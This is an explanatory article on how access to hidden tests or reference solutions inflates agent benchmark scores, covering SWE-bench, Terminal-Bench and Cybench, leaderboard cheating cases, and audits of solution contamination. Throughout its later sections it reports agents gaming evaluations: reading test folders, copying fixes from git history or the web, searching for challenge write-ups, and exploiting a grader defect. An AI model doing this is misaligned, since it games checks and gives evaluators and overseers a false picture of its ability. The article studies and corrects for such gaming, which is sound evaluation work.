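# Test-oracle access during agent development: how reading hidden tests or reference solutions inflates benchmark scores

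## How an agent benchmark grades work, and what counts as oracle access

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for measuring AI agents. An agent is a language model plus a harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code that let the model read files, run commands and submit a result. Developers report benchmark scores when they release a model, and engineers use them day to day to check whether a change to a harness helped.

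Agent benchmarks mostly grade work automatically. Each task comes with a test oracle, the software-testing term for whatever determines whether an output is correct. The oracle is usually a set of tests, grader code, or a reference solution (a known correct answer) that the grader compares with the agent's result. If the oracle's contents reach the agent, or the people and programs that build the agent, the score can rise without the agent getting better at new tasks.

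### One task from issue to score

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks drawn from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from a pull request, a set of code changes that a contributor proposed and the project accepted. The pull request had to resolve a reported issue and change the project's test files. A script puts changes to files with a word like "test" in their path into the test patch, and all other changes into the reference solution. The benchmark includes a task only if at least one test fails before the reference solution is applied and passes afterward.

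Task 11451, for example, comes from Django, a framework for building websites. According to the issue, Django's login function should not query the database when the username is missing. The contributor fixed this with two lines that make the function return early if the username or password is missing. The agent receives the issue text and Django's code from before that fix, inside a container (an isolated environment with its own file system), and must write its own patch.

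| Step | What the agent can reach | Where the oracle is |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Nothing yet | Tests and reference solution sit in the task's data record; the container holds only the pre-fix repository |
| Agent run | Issue text, pre-fix code, the project's existing tests | Still in the data record, outside the container |
| Hand-over | Nothing new; the agent's edits leave as a patch file | Unchanged |
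| Grading | Nothing; the agent has stopped | The grader applies the agent's patch and the test patch to a clean copy of the repository, then runs the tests |
| Score | Nothing | The grader records "resolved" or "not resolved"; the benchmark score is the share resolved |

Grading doesn't use the reference solution, because an earlier run of it already determined which tests must pass. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference*, though, anyone can submit the reference patch as if it were an agent's to check that the installation works. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains that the tests for the bug must all pass, the tests for existing behaviour must all still pass, and a partial fix scores zero, just as an empty patch does.

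The tests are hidden only from the agent. Jimenez and colleagues published all the task records, including the reference solutions and tests, so any developer can read them.

Other benchmarks use tests and reference solutions differently. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line jobs such as compiling code or configuring a system. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists a written instruction, a container, a test suite and a worked solution as the four components of each job. The grader inspects the container's final state rather than a patch, so the tests have to enter that container at some point. *MetaPI* (2026) notes that they go in only after the agent has finished. τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, needs its reference solution during grading. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes how the grader replays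 a reference sequence of actions and compares the resulting database with the one the agent left.

The terms also vary. *SkillsBench* (2026) tests skills, which are reusable instructions that an agent loads before a task. It calls the reference solution the "oracle" and the tests the "verifier", and admits a task only once the reference solution passes the tests. Oracle access covers access to both, since either can reveal the answer.

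### Who sees the oracle, when, and how much of it

Cases of oracle access differ in who sees the oracle, at what stage, and in how much detail.

The viewer may be the running agent, which opens a test file left in its container. It may be a developer, who reads the published tests and writes what they require into the prompt. Or it may be an optimiser, meaning a person or program that revises an artifact (a prompt, skill, memory file or whole harness) after looking at results. A developer who reads tests is also an optimiser, but automated optimisers deserve separate attention because they can go through hundreds of results without anyone checking what they learn.

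Which safeguard can work depends on when the agent gets oracle access. Terminal-Bench keeps the tests out of the container until the agent stops, which prevents the agent from reading them during the scored run. This doesn't help if the prompt already contains the answers when the run begins, which is the issue in disputed entries on Terminal-Bench's leaderboard. In such a run, the agent never opens a forbidden file, and the record of its actions, called its trajectory, can look legitimate.

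An agent can also see the solution during the scored run without bypassing any restrictions. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) found tasks in which the issue text or the comments under it already contained the fix, so a model given this material could copy the solution from its instructions. Jimenez and colleagues had foreseen part of this problem, and they excluded comments written after the pull request's first commit and left the pull request's own discussion out of their experiments. An agent can also find the fix in a repository that still contains its later history.

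Even partial information about the reference solution, such as which files it edits, can raise a score substantially. Jimenez and colleagues ran a variant of their benchmark that gave the model those files without the edits. They called this the "oracle" setting and considered it less realistic, since an engineer would not know in advance which files to change. Claude 2, their best model, solved 4.8% of tasks in this setting, against 1.96% when a standard search method chose the files. Trimming the files to the lines around the true edit raised the figure to 5.9%. The hint more than doubled the score, but Claude 2 was a weak model that could not search the code itself, and a current agent would presumably gain less.

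An optimiser that never sees tests or solutions may still learn which tasks passed. Results can reveal information about the hidden answers, particularly when they are numbers rather than pass-or-fail verdicts. On one task in *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of learning from feedback, an agent received the size of its error on each case. It used the errors to form equations and reconstructed the hidden answers over more than 400 submissions.

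A single total score reveals the least about the tests each time a developer sees it, but the information adds up over repeated runs. Someone who tries fifty versions of a harness on the final tasks and keeps the best one has selected partly for luck. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) traces this point to older statistical work showing that repeated selection on a fixed held-out set overfits that set, and that the best of several noisy estimates is biased upward. Access to total scores therefore belongs in the classification, even though nobody involved has seen a test.

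### When reading the answers is legitimate

Jimenez and colleagues used supervised learning to train SWE-Llama from a pool of 19,000 issues paired with the changes that resolved them. These examples came from 37 projects, none of them among the 12 in the benchmark. Although the model learned from thousands of reference solutions, its benchmark score was still a fair measurement because none of those solutions belonged to a benchmark task.

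Work on prompts and harnesses can follow the same rule. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) splits the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 into 36 development tasks and 53 held-out tasks, balanced for difficulty. Its agents iterate only on the development tasks. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which measures how well language models improve a harness, gives the optimiser graded feedback on development and validation tasks but no access to the test partition during the search.

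The tasks therefore fall into three groups. The optimiser uses results from the search set (or training set) to write its revisions. The validation set is used to choose among finished candidates, and the held-out test set is used only for the final score.

A reported score is unreliable if it includes tasks whose oracles shaped the agent. The most obvious mistake is to report the search-set score as the agent's ability. A less obvious one is to report the winning candidate's validation score, which is too high because the winner was probably lucky on those tasks. Worse, an automated optimiser with access to the test set may read it or change the split to drop tasks the agent fails. *EvoSkill v2* (2026), a system that writes skills automatically, guards against both by never sending validation or test attempts to the optimiser's machine. It explains that after either kind of interference,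 "the run looks exactly like a run that worked."

A clean split protects the measurement but does not ensure that the lessons from the search set are any good. Software engineers found this out with program-repair tools, before language models wrote much code. In the early 2010s, these tools took a buggy program and its tests, generated many small edits, and kept one that made every test pass. Evaluations mostly judged the result by those same tests. In 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues checked such patches against tests the tools had not used, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*

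The study used 998 buggy student programs from an introductory programming course. Each assignment had two independent test suites, one written by the instructor from the specification and one generated automatically from a correct implementation. Two repair tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, used the instructor's tests to produce patches. For each tool, the median patch passed all of the instructor's tests and 75% of the generated tests (the means on the generated tests were 68.7% for GenProg and 72.1% for TrpAutoRepair). When a program was already nearly correct, both tools were more likely to break behaviour than to fix it.

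In one of their examples, the assignment was to return the median of three integers, and this time GenProg worked from the generated tests. It produced a program that returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. Only one of the six tests (2, 0, 1) has a second number smaller than the first, and its third number happens to be the median. The program therefore passes all six tests, but it returns 8 for (6, 2, 8), where the median is 6.

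The students also overfitted. Their final programs often failed the independent suite, even though they had seen only how many tests their submissions passed, never the tests themselves. Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between the students and the tools. The exercises were only a couple of dozen lines long, so the 75% figure does not carry over to large software or to agents. But the same risk of overfitting to visible cases exists when an optimiser changes a harness instead of a patch and is scored on whole tasks instead of single tests.

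### Inflation, with numbers

Inflation is the measured score minus the score that the same agent would get on comparable new tasks without oracle access:

inflation = score on the benchmark − score on comparable new tasks

Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 benchmark tasks. Its developer reads the hidden tests for the failed tasks and adds a page of notes to the prompt. Some notes are sound general advice, such as checking that an output file exists before stopping. Others apply to only one task, such as the exact function name that a test looks up. The revised agent solves 68 of the benchmark tasks and 56 of 100 new tasks of the same kind, whose tests nobody on the project has seen. Inflation is the difference, 68 − 56 = 12 points. If the original agent also solves 50 of the new tasks, the revision raised the score on them by 6 points. This gain is the transfer, and it is one third of the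 18-point gain on the benchmark.

Running the original agent on the new tasks is better than assuming its score. If it solves 45 of them and the revised agent solves 51, the revised agent's raw gap is now 17 points, but the new tasks appear to be about 5 points harder. Subtracting those 5 points gives an inflation of 12 again. This could also be partly due to chance. With 100 tasks on each side and one attempt per task, the standard error of the difference between 68 and 56 is about 7 points, so an inflation of 12 is only suggestive. With 500 tasks on each side, the standard error falls to about 3 points.

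The hard part of applying the definition is making the two sets comparable. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) applied the same subtraction to language models on part of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. It created a replacement set and ran four tests of whether the new questions were distinguishable from the old before calculating the difference for 20 models. Agent tasks take far more work to write than quiz questions because each needs its own software environment, which is probably why most studies hold back part of an existing benchmark instead.

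Held-out tasks share their benchmark's grader and procedures, so testing on them can miss shortcuts that exploit either one. An earlier version of EvoSkill v2, set to maximise its score on a spreadsheet benchmark, found a defect in the grader and wrote a skill to exploit it. Isolating the test tasks does not stop such an exploit from working, because the same defective grader scores them. *Bad Genius* (2026) distinguishes these benchmark-wide shortcuts, which persist on held-out tasks, from shortcuts that depend on recognising a particular task and fail on a new one.

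Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, use a different subtraction that can detect them. They take the score obtained through a shortcut and subtract the score on the same task without it. In their paired comparisons the gap ran from 0.45 to 1.00. Those figures describe the affected tasks, not the error in a whole benchmark score. In the example above, a dozen tasks solved purely from leaked notes would each show a gap of 1.00, while the benchmark score would be 12 points too high. Shao and colleagues also require evidence that the agent used the exposed material, since a file it never opens does not inflate its score.

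### Memorised answers and bad tests

Scores also mislead for reasons unrelated to oracle access during agent development. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, 500 SWE-bench tasks it had selected with the help of software engineers in 2024. The best reported score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and memorised solutions as the reasons, and states that the model does not see the tests.

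The test audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests were too narrow and enforced details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, the tests for one task in pylint, a code checker, import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses another one fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked behavior the task didn't describe. One task from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests cover three. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous defects. The 59.4% rate can't be extrapolated to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model did not solve consistently. But the audit found about 82 faulty problems,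 which puts a lower bound of about 16% on the faulty share of all 500.

Narrow and wide tests lower scores, while memorisation raises them, most of all on tasks with unstated requirements. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from Django, needs a parameter named `edit_only` that the issue does not specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce reference solutions or exact task wording for some tasks. GPT-5.2, given the task's number and a fragment of its description, supplied the fix for Django 11451, which is an early return when the username or password is missing.

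Tests can also be too weak. *SWE-Bench+* describes a patch that passed although it reversed only the keys of a dictionary, where the correct fix reverses the whole dictionary. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) identified a flaw in the benchmark's validation process that weakens its test suites, and generated extra tests to expose plausible but wrong patches. OpenAI had recommended the newer SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken. Most of the fault categories it lists make correct work fail, but in 9.4% of tasks human reviewers named tests that let incomplete fixes pass as the main fault. Ganhotra (2026) objects in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI did not publish task-by-task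 labels for either audit, so outsiders cannot recompute scores on the sound tasks.

Faulty grading code can inflate scores even when no agent, developer or optimiser has seen an answer. Chen scored 4,320 τ-bench runs and obtained a success rate of 94.3%. The benchmark's reward function replays the reference solution in the database and doesn't restore the previous state. Chen's own harness read the database again after that replay, so it graded the reference solution instead of the agent's work. Replaying the agents' recorded actions on a clean database lowered the success rate to 65.5% and changed which agent ranked first. The error was larger than the inflation in the worked example. The benchmark's own runner is unaffected because it doesn't read the database a second time.

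When an investigator compares scores on old and new tasks, weak tests raise both scores if the same people wrote both sets in the same way, so their effect mostly cancels out. Memorised answers raise only the old scores, because the new tasks are not in the training data, and a naive comparison would mistake this increase for the effect of oracle access. Running the original harness with the same model on both sets removes most of that error, just as it corrects for difficulty. The correction is imperfect because a harness can itself prompt a model to recall answers. OpenAI's probes drew out solutions partly by quoting a task's identifier, and a harness that passes the identifier to the model may accidentally do the same.

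## How test answers get into prompts, skills and agent code

A harness can carry an answer itself, and then the model has nothing to recall. The answer enters during development, sometimes long before the scored run:

1. A developer opens the tests or the reference solution for a task that the agent failed. Or an authoring agent, a model whose job is to write prompts or skills, comes across those files while it works.
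2. The developer or authoring agent writes what the files revealed into an artifact, such as a prompt, a skill or a piece of harness code.
3. The developer submits the agent with the artifact inside it.
4. When the scored run begins, the harness loads the artifact into the model's context or executes it as code.
5. The model follows the artifact, and its output passes the tests.

From step 4 on, the trajectory can look legitimate because it shows the agent reading some instructions and then doing the job quickly. A careful reviewer might notice that the agent uses a number or a function name without having found it anywhere. Even that clue can be missing if the answer is in compiled code, because a trajectory records only the agent's actions.

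Test answers can also get into an agent without anyone reading them. A setup script can copy a whole test folder, a prompt template can include a file of examples that nobody checked, and an optimiser can reuse parts of harnesses that other people tuned to the same tasks.

### From stored answers to rules that fit one test

An artifact can contain anything from the finished answer to a general-sounding rule that happens to suit one test. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Terminal-Bench task, `db-wal-recovery`, that can illustrate the whole range. SQLite, a common database program, first writes recent changes to a separate file called the write-ahead log. In this task, each byte of the log has been scrambled by XOR with the key 0x42, and applying XOR with the same key restores it. The agent must recover the full table and save it as `recovered.json`,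 and the tests compare every row with known values.

The notes in the table are invented, but each is something that a developer who had seen the solution could write.

| Form | A note for this task | Effect on a different recovery task |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answer | The finished `recovered.json`, ready to copy into place | Wrong output |
| Expected values | "Row 1 is 150 and row 2 is 250" | Wrong output, unless the agent ignores the note |
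| File and column names | "Read `main.db-wal` and write 11 entries to `recovered.json`" | The agent looks for a missing file or pads the table to 11 rows |
| Task-specific recipe | "XOR the log with 0x42, open the database, export the table" | Failure if the key or the kind of damage differs |
| Rule fitted to one test | "An unreadable database log is XOR-scrambled" | Occasional help, otherwise wasted time |

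Some names give an agent more help than others. The output path in this example is already in the task's instructions, so a note repeating it adds nothing on this task and only does harm on others. The function name `get_annotation` in the pylint task helps more, because no fix can pass without it.

Benchmarks that measure skills have had to turn these distinctions into rules. *SkillsBench* bans skills from including task-specific filenames, paths, identifiers or constants, expected outputs, references to particular test cases, and exact command sequences that solve a task. Skill authors must also write each skill independently of the benchmark's task specifications. An automated reviewer built on Claude checks each contributed task for violations and rejects those that fail. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) applies much the same rule and never shows the agent reference solutions or grading code.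 Both benchmarks estimate a skill's value by comparing results on the same task with and without it. If the skill contains the answer, this comparison counts the gain from having the answer as the value of good advice.

A detail can be acceptable while an agent works on one task but become leakage if the agent keeps it afterward. *SkillRevise* (2026), a method for improving skills from records of their use, makes this distinction. Repository tasks often name files and tests in their instructions, and the agent may use those names during the current repair, but a skill kept afterward must not contain a patch recipe for that repository. On other benchmarks, a retained skill must describe paths and values as things to discover or validate, so "the date is in column 4" would become "find the column that holds dates".

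A manual audit for *SkillRevise* found no direct answers in the retained skills. *SkillRevise* acknowledges that the audit can't rule out leakage in discarded drafts, and that test feedback can still push a skill toward whatever the tests check. *SkillEvolver* (2026) uses a separate agent to check skills for hardcoded values and wording borrowed from a single task.

Inspection works best on stored answers and expected values, because a reviewer can search the artifact for strings that also occur in the solution. It works worst on fitted rules, which contain no such strings. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026) found one skill in which "create a summary file when one is required" had turned into an instruction to always create one. The new instruction contains nothing that identifies a task. The long-term memory that Lin and colleagues' system wrote for its agent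 is harder to judge. One of its twelve lessons is about cancelling jobs queued beyond a limit, which is sound engineering advice but narrow enough that it may well come from a single task.

### The same lesson written two ways

Suppose a developer has studied the solution to `db-wal-recovery` and wants to help the agent. One possible instruction encodes the answer:

> Decode `main.db-wal` by XORing every byte with 0x42. The table has 11 rows. Row 1 is 150, not 100, and row 2 is 250, not 200.

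Another teaches a method:

> Copy the log before opening the database, because opening it can merge and delete the log. If the log is unreadable, compare its first bytes with those the file format requires, and work out what changed them. A log can alter existing rows as well as add new ones, so check both before you finish.

Either instruction should get the agent through the benchmark task, but they lead to different results on a new task with other data and another key, say 0x17. There, the instruction that contains the answer makes the agent decode the log into nonsense and gives it two wrong values.

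The method still works in the new task. A SQLite log normally starts with the bytes 37 7f 06. In the benchmark task, the scrambled file starts with 75 3d 44, and XORing the two sequences byte by byte gives the key, 42, three times. In the new task, the file starts with 20 68 11, and the same calculation gives 17 three times. If the three results had disagreed, the agent would have learned that the damage was not a one-byte XOR and that it needed another approach, which it could not have learned from the encoded instruction.

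Lin and colleagues report that their automated optimiser's response to this task was more general than either note. One of the agent's first two attempts failed. In it, the agent opened the database, which made the log disappear, and then guessed the missing rows from a pattern in the five visible ones. Its final check only confirmed that the output had 11 entries. The optimiser added 68 lines to the system prompt, containing eight rules that mention neither SQLite nor logs. One rule is not to extrapolate from a few visible samples. Another is to finish with a check that matches what the evaluator will test, instead of a convenient substitute such as counting rows.

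The agent then passed both attempts, and did so again in every later round. The optimiser hadn't listed this task among those it expected the rules to fix, which is some evidence that no rule was tailored to it. The evidence is weak, since one extra success in two attempts could be luck.

Good wording does not remove inflation either. The method note lists three difficulties to watch for, all of which occur in the task its writer had studied. It would probably help with many recovery jobs, but it is bound to help most with this one. A reader can tell from the text that a note would still apply if the data changed, but how much of the gain would carry over to new tasks has to be measured.

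### OB-1, Pilot and ForgeCode

The best-documented cases of answers inside submitted agents come from the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard. In an undated notice, Terminal-Bench's maintainers distinguish reward hacking from cheating. A model reward hacks when it exploits a loophole to pass a task without showing the ability the task should measure, most often by finding a solution on the internet. A submitter cheats by altering the benchmark to the agent's advantage or giving the agent task-specific information. The notice lists three agents under cheating.

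OpenBlock's agent, OB-1, had encrypted solutions stored in its binary, the compiled program that runs the agent. Storing solutions directly is the crudest way for an agent to carry answers, but encryption hides them from a simple text search. The maintainers removed OB-1 from the leaderboard, and OpenBlock apologised publicly. The notice includes no explanation from the company for the stored solutions. According to the notice, OB-1's original submission to Terminal-Bench 1.0 had earlier modified the time limits. OpenBlock claimed not to have known that this counted as cheating, and resubmitted shortly afterwards.

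Pilot, from QuantFlow, uploaded each task's `tests/` folder during setup, so the agent could access the tests from the start. QuantFlow claimed that it had accidentally left the upload in from its continuous-integration code, the scripts that automatically test a program whenever its developers change it. The explanation seems plausible, because a team that tests its agent internally needs the grading files and could easily forget to remove the script that fetches them before an official submission. The maintainers removed Pilot and invited QuantFlow to resubmit.

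Shao and colleagues count exposed material only if the agent used it, which matters for a case like Pilot's. The research group DebugML found that the agent read the tests in 415 of 429 Pilot runs, or about 97%. Whatever the reason the folder was there, the agent regularly read its contents, and the trajectories show it opening the files. Reading a test still gives an agent less than having a solution. An agent that knows which values a test compares can sometimes just write them out, but if the test runs a compiled program, the agent still has to get the program to compile. Pilot's score therefore probably reflected some real ability, though nobody can tell how much from the score alone.

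ForgeCode's agent begins each task by writing an `AGENTS.md` file, a common format for instructions that coding agents read before starting work. According to the maintainers, in multiple instances the agent downloaded the task's solution from the internet and included it in that file. Anything that read the file afterwards received the answer as part of its instructions. The maintainers changed the scores for those trials to zero. They do not report any explanation from the ForgeCode team or any removal from the leaderboard.

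ForgeCode doesn't fit neatly into either definition. A model that finds a solution online is reward hacking, for which the maintainers score the trial zero. But a component that ForgeCode's developers built had put the solution in the instructions, and the notice lists the case under cheating. This difficulty will recur wherever an agent writes its own artifacts, because nobody on the team may have known what a particular file contained. The maintainers have since tightened the submission rules. Among other changes, an automated judge now reviews every passing run.

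### Answers that arrive with borrowed material

Developers can also unknowingly copy test answers from a source they have good reason to trust. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks, including τ-bench. For the τ-bench airline tasks, they used the few-shot agent from the benchmark's official repository. This agent gives the model worked examples to imitate in its prompt, and it loaded them from a data file in the repository that contained tasks from the test set.

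Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after about $1,000 worth of runs. They were using Docent, a tool in which a language model searches agent logs for specified behaviour, to look for benchmark gaming, among other things. They excluded all 550 affected transcripts, which came from 12 model configurations, and concluded that the leak made any accuracy measurement from that agent meaningless. They add that they might have published the inflated numbers without the log analysis.

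The leak is well established, but this case doesn't show how much it inflated scores. Kapoor and colleagues discarded the scores instead of rerunning the agent with clean examples, and they don't report how many test tasks the file contained. If it contained only a few of the airline tasks, most of the scores could have been nearly right, but nobody could have known that from the scores. Anyone else who ran the official few-shot agent with that file had the same problem.

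Borrowing can also bring in the results of other people's tuning, even when no test answers are copied. Lin and colleagues built Agentic Harness Engineering, a system that improves a harness over repeated rounds. It runs the agent on all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, has a second agent diagnose the failures, and lets a third agent (the optimiser) edit the harness. Lin and colleagues started with a bare harness, which had a single tool for running shell commands, because with one already fitted to the benchmark they could not have told whether a gain came from their method or from the starting point.

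During the first round, however, a web-research agent collects material about the best existing coding agents. Its stated purpose is to maximise scores on Terminal-Bench. It is asked to find the leaderboard scores of at least ten top agents and exact system prompts, tool definitions, control code and numerical settings, as well as techniques that other teams tried and dropped. It starts from ten supplied web sources, then runs 15 to 20 searches and writes a skill file of 400 to 800 lines for the optimiser to read.

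None of this involves requesting task answers, and the optimiser's instructions forbid hardcoding solutions or reconstructing tests from trajectories. Copied settings can still contain information about the benchmark. If another team tried several retry limits on these 89 tasks and published the best one, that number partly reflects the tasks' results, and an optimiser that copies it benefits from the search without running it. Verbatim copying could also bring in stored solutions. OB-1 shows that an agent on this leaderboard could contain them, and an optimiser that collects other teams' prompts and code has no dependable way to recognise task-specific notes among them. There is no evidence that Lin and colleagues' system picked up any such material.

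Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the same system with its retrieval component switched off in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. They wanted any improvement to come from feedback on the agent's own attempts rather than from "retrieving benchmark-specific harnesses externally".

It is unknown how much the skills contribute, because Lin and colleagues tested the evolved memory, tools, control code and system prompt separately but not the skills. Their full system raised GPT-5.4's single-attempt score from 69.7% to 77.0%. When Wang and colleagues ran the same model with retrieval off and test results available, its score rose from 75.9% to 78.6%. The smaller gain is what one would expect if retrieval had helped Lin and colleagues' agent, but the evidence is weak because Wang and colleagues also used a repaired version of the benchmark, ran half as many rounds,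 made one attempt per task in each round instead of two, and started from a higher score.

### Accident and intent

These cases cover most of the range from innocent to deliberate. Kapoor and colleagues used an official file as its publishers had supplied it. QuantFlow says the test folders got in by accident when it adapted its continuous-integration code for the submission. ForgeCode's agent fetched solutions by itself, and its developers may or may not have known. OpenBlock's encrypted solutions are the hardest to explain as an oversight, because someone had to take the extra step of encrypting them.

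The motive makes no difference to the arithmetic of the score. Let *a* be the share of tasks for which the agent carries a working answer, and *p* the rate at which it solves the others. Then

score = *a* + (1 − *a*)*p*

An agent scores 73% if it has answers to a tenth of the tasks and solves 70% of the rest, or if it has answers to half of the tasks and solves only 46% of the rest. A reader who doesn't know *a*, the share of tasks whose answers the agent has, cannot tell these two cases apart from the score. An agent with answers to every task scores 100% however weak it is. The same files produce the same results whether the team planted the answers or overlooked them.

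The score can be corrected only once someone identifies the affected tasks, and the result depends on the correction used. In the 73% example, leaving out the affected tenth gives 70%, a fair estimate if the remaining tasks are typical. Scoring that tenth as zero, as the Terminal-Bench maintainers did with ForgeCode's trials, gives 63%, which deliberately understates the agent's ability as a penalty. Neither correction would have been much use for Pilot, because by DebugML's count only 14 of the 429 runs did not involve reading the tests.

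Terminal-Bench's definition of cheating does not require intent, so Pilot counts as cheating even if QuantFlow's account is entirely true. Intent matters later, when the maintainers decide case by case whether an organisation may resubmit. It also affects how far to trust a team's other results and what kind of check would have helped. A list of the files that an agent uploads would have exposed Pilot's test folder before the first run, but it would have missed the problem with OB-1, whose binary would have looked like an ordinary program file.

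## When answers are within the agent's reach during a scored run

An agent with no answers in its prompt, skills or code can still find them while it works. Benchmarks made from real bugs are especially vulnerable, because the bugs were fixed long ago and the fixes are usually public. SWE-bench keeps its own copy of the tests and the reference solution outside the container, but other copies can remain in the project's history, on the web, or in files that the benchmark's builders forgot to delete.

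An agent may solve a task with information that the evaluator did not intend it to have, and that it would not have in the real setting the task imitates. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this solution contamination. Unlike memorisation, it happens during the run, so it can affect even a model released before the benchmark's tasks existed.

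### History, the web and leftover files

Git, the version-control system most software projects use, stores all versions of the code in a hidden folder. When benchmark builders prepare a task, they restore the visible files to their state before the fix. Later versions remain in the hidden folder, so an agent that searches the history may find the fix. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) notes that users found this leak first in SWE-bench's containers and later in those of SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks from 11 projects.

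SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed later history from their containers, but older copies are still in use. Jain explains in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had downloaded its copies before this change. An agent that reads later history does not always find the answer. In logs from SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found Claude Opus 4 reading later commits (saved sets of changes), including one that altered tests related to its issue, but never the fix itself.

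The fix is often on the web, in the project's public repository. Shao and colleagues describe a SWE-Bench Pro task from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, in which the agent had to add support for importing data from another catalogue. The task's identifier contained the hash of the commit that held the solution. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, cloned the repository, found that commit and copied the finished files from it. In CAISI's logs, OpenAI's o3 sometimes installed the newest release of the library it was supposed to repair and read the corrected code there. Evaluators can't easily prevent this by blocking all internet access, because many tasks require the agent to install packages.

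Published answers are a problem outside software too. Frontier Science is an OpenAI benchmark of scientific research tasks whose solutions appear in the source papers. Shao and colleagues audited 494 passing runs by two models and judged the score misleading in 331 of them, mostly because the agent had found the paper and copied its solution instead of deriving one.

The clearest case of leftover files is a SWE-Bench Pro task from Ansible, a tool for administering servers. The agent had to fix how Ansible handles SSH connections. According to Shao and colleagues, the container included a readable copy of the repository in a temporary folder, and that copy contained the finished solution and the hidden tests. The agent extracted the test file and ran it. It then confirmed that every source file it had changed matched the finished version byte for byte, and submitted the project's own patch.

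This was one of 14 SWE-Bench Pro runs, out of 130 examined, in which the audit found a shortcut that affected the score. The auditors already considered those 130 runs suspicious, so the 11% rate is not an estimate for the benchmark as a whole. CAISI made a similar mistake in its own evaluations when it left the answer to a security challenge in a configuration file, which it discovered only after agents had found the answer.

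Some agents start looking for a solution because they find evidence in the environment that one already exists. Jain describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data files. The agent tried to reproduce the bug, but the copy of jq installed in its container already included the fix. The agent inferred that somebody had already solved the problem and began to search for the solution.

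### How often agents read the answer

Published rates range from a fraction of a percent to more than half of all successes. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in November 2025, give some of the lowest. They counted a success due to solution contamination in 0.3% of Cybench logs and 0.1% of SWE-bench Verified logs. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a vulnerable system to obtain a secret string, the flag. Many come from past competitions whose contestants later published write-ups.

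Both figures are lower bounds. A language model searched old logs for suspicious behavior and people confirmed each success, so they exclude any cases the search missed. The figures also combine results from models that behaved differently. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 produced both cases in 498 tasks, and the other four models produced none. On Cybench, GPT-5 accounted for three cases and o3 for one.

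In July 2026, the security company Dreadnode found far more cheating on the same benchmark. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. The baseline prompt, used in 506 of the runs, did not forbid looking for answers. Of the 210 baseline runs that passed, 78 (37.1%) involved cheating. Nearly all baseline cheating involved web searches, though some agents also searched their own containers for the flag.

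Those 78 runs are 15.4% of the baseline total, about fifty times CAISI's rate of 0.3%. Newer models probably explain part of the difference, and Dreadnode gave its agents dedicated search tools. The definitions also differ. Kouremetis and colleagues counted a search as cheating if it named the competition or asked for a write-up, whether or not the agent downloaded a solution. In some of the 78 runs, the agent may therefore have searched, found nothing useful and solved the challenge itself.

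Cursor's audit of SWE-Bench Pro produced a higher rate than Dreadnode's. An auditing agent reviewed 731 trajectories from Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting, without seeing which runs had passed. It classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Jain reports that Opus found the accepted change or the corrected file on the web in 57% of trajectories, and took the fix from the repository's history in 9%.

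Newer models do not always look for answers more often. When Dan and colleagues left the network open on their revised version of SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own repository in 25. The setup may explain much of the contrast with Opus 4.8. Jain notes that the model tried to find the answer more often when the prompt told it to keep working without stopping. The access rate therefore depends on the harness and prompt as well as the model, and an evaluator who changes the harness or prompt should measure it again.

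### Counting the passes as failures, or running again

Once an audit has found such runs, an evaluator can correct the score in two ways, and the results can be very far apart.

When Dreadnode counted the 78 cheated passes as failures, the baseline pass rate fell from 41.5% (210 of 506) to 26.1% (132 of 506). The correction lowered some models' scores much more than others'. GPT-5.4 passed 10 of the 23 challenges, but only 2 without cheating, while GPT-5.5 passed 19, 15 of them without cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues call the corrected figure the solve rate and argue that evaluators should report it wherever agents can cheat.

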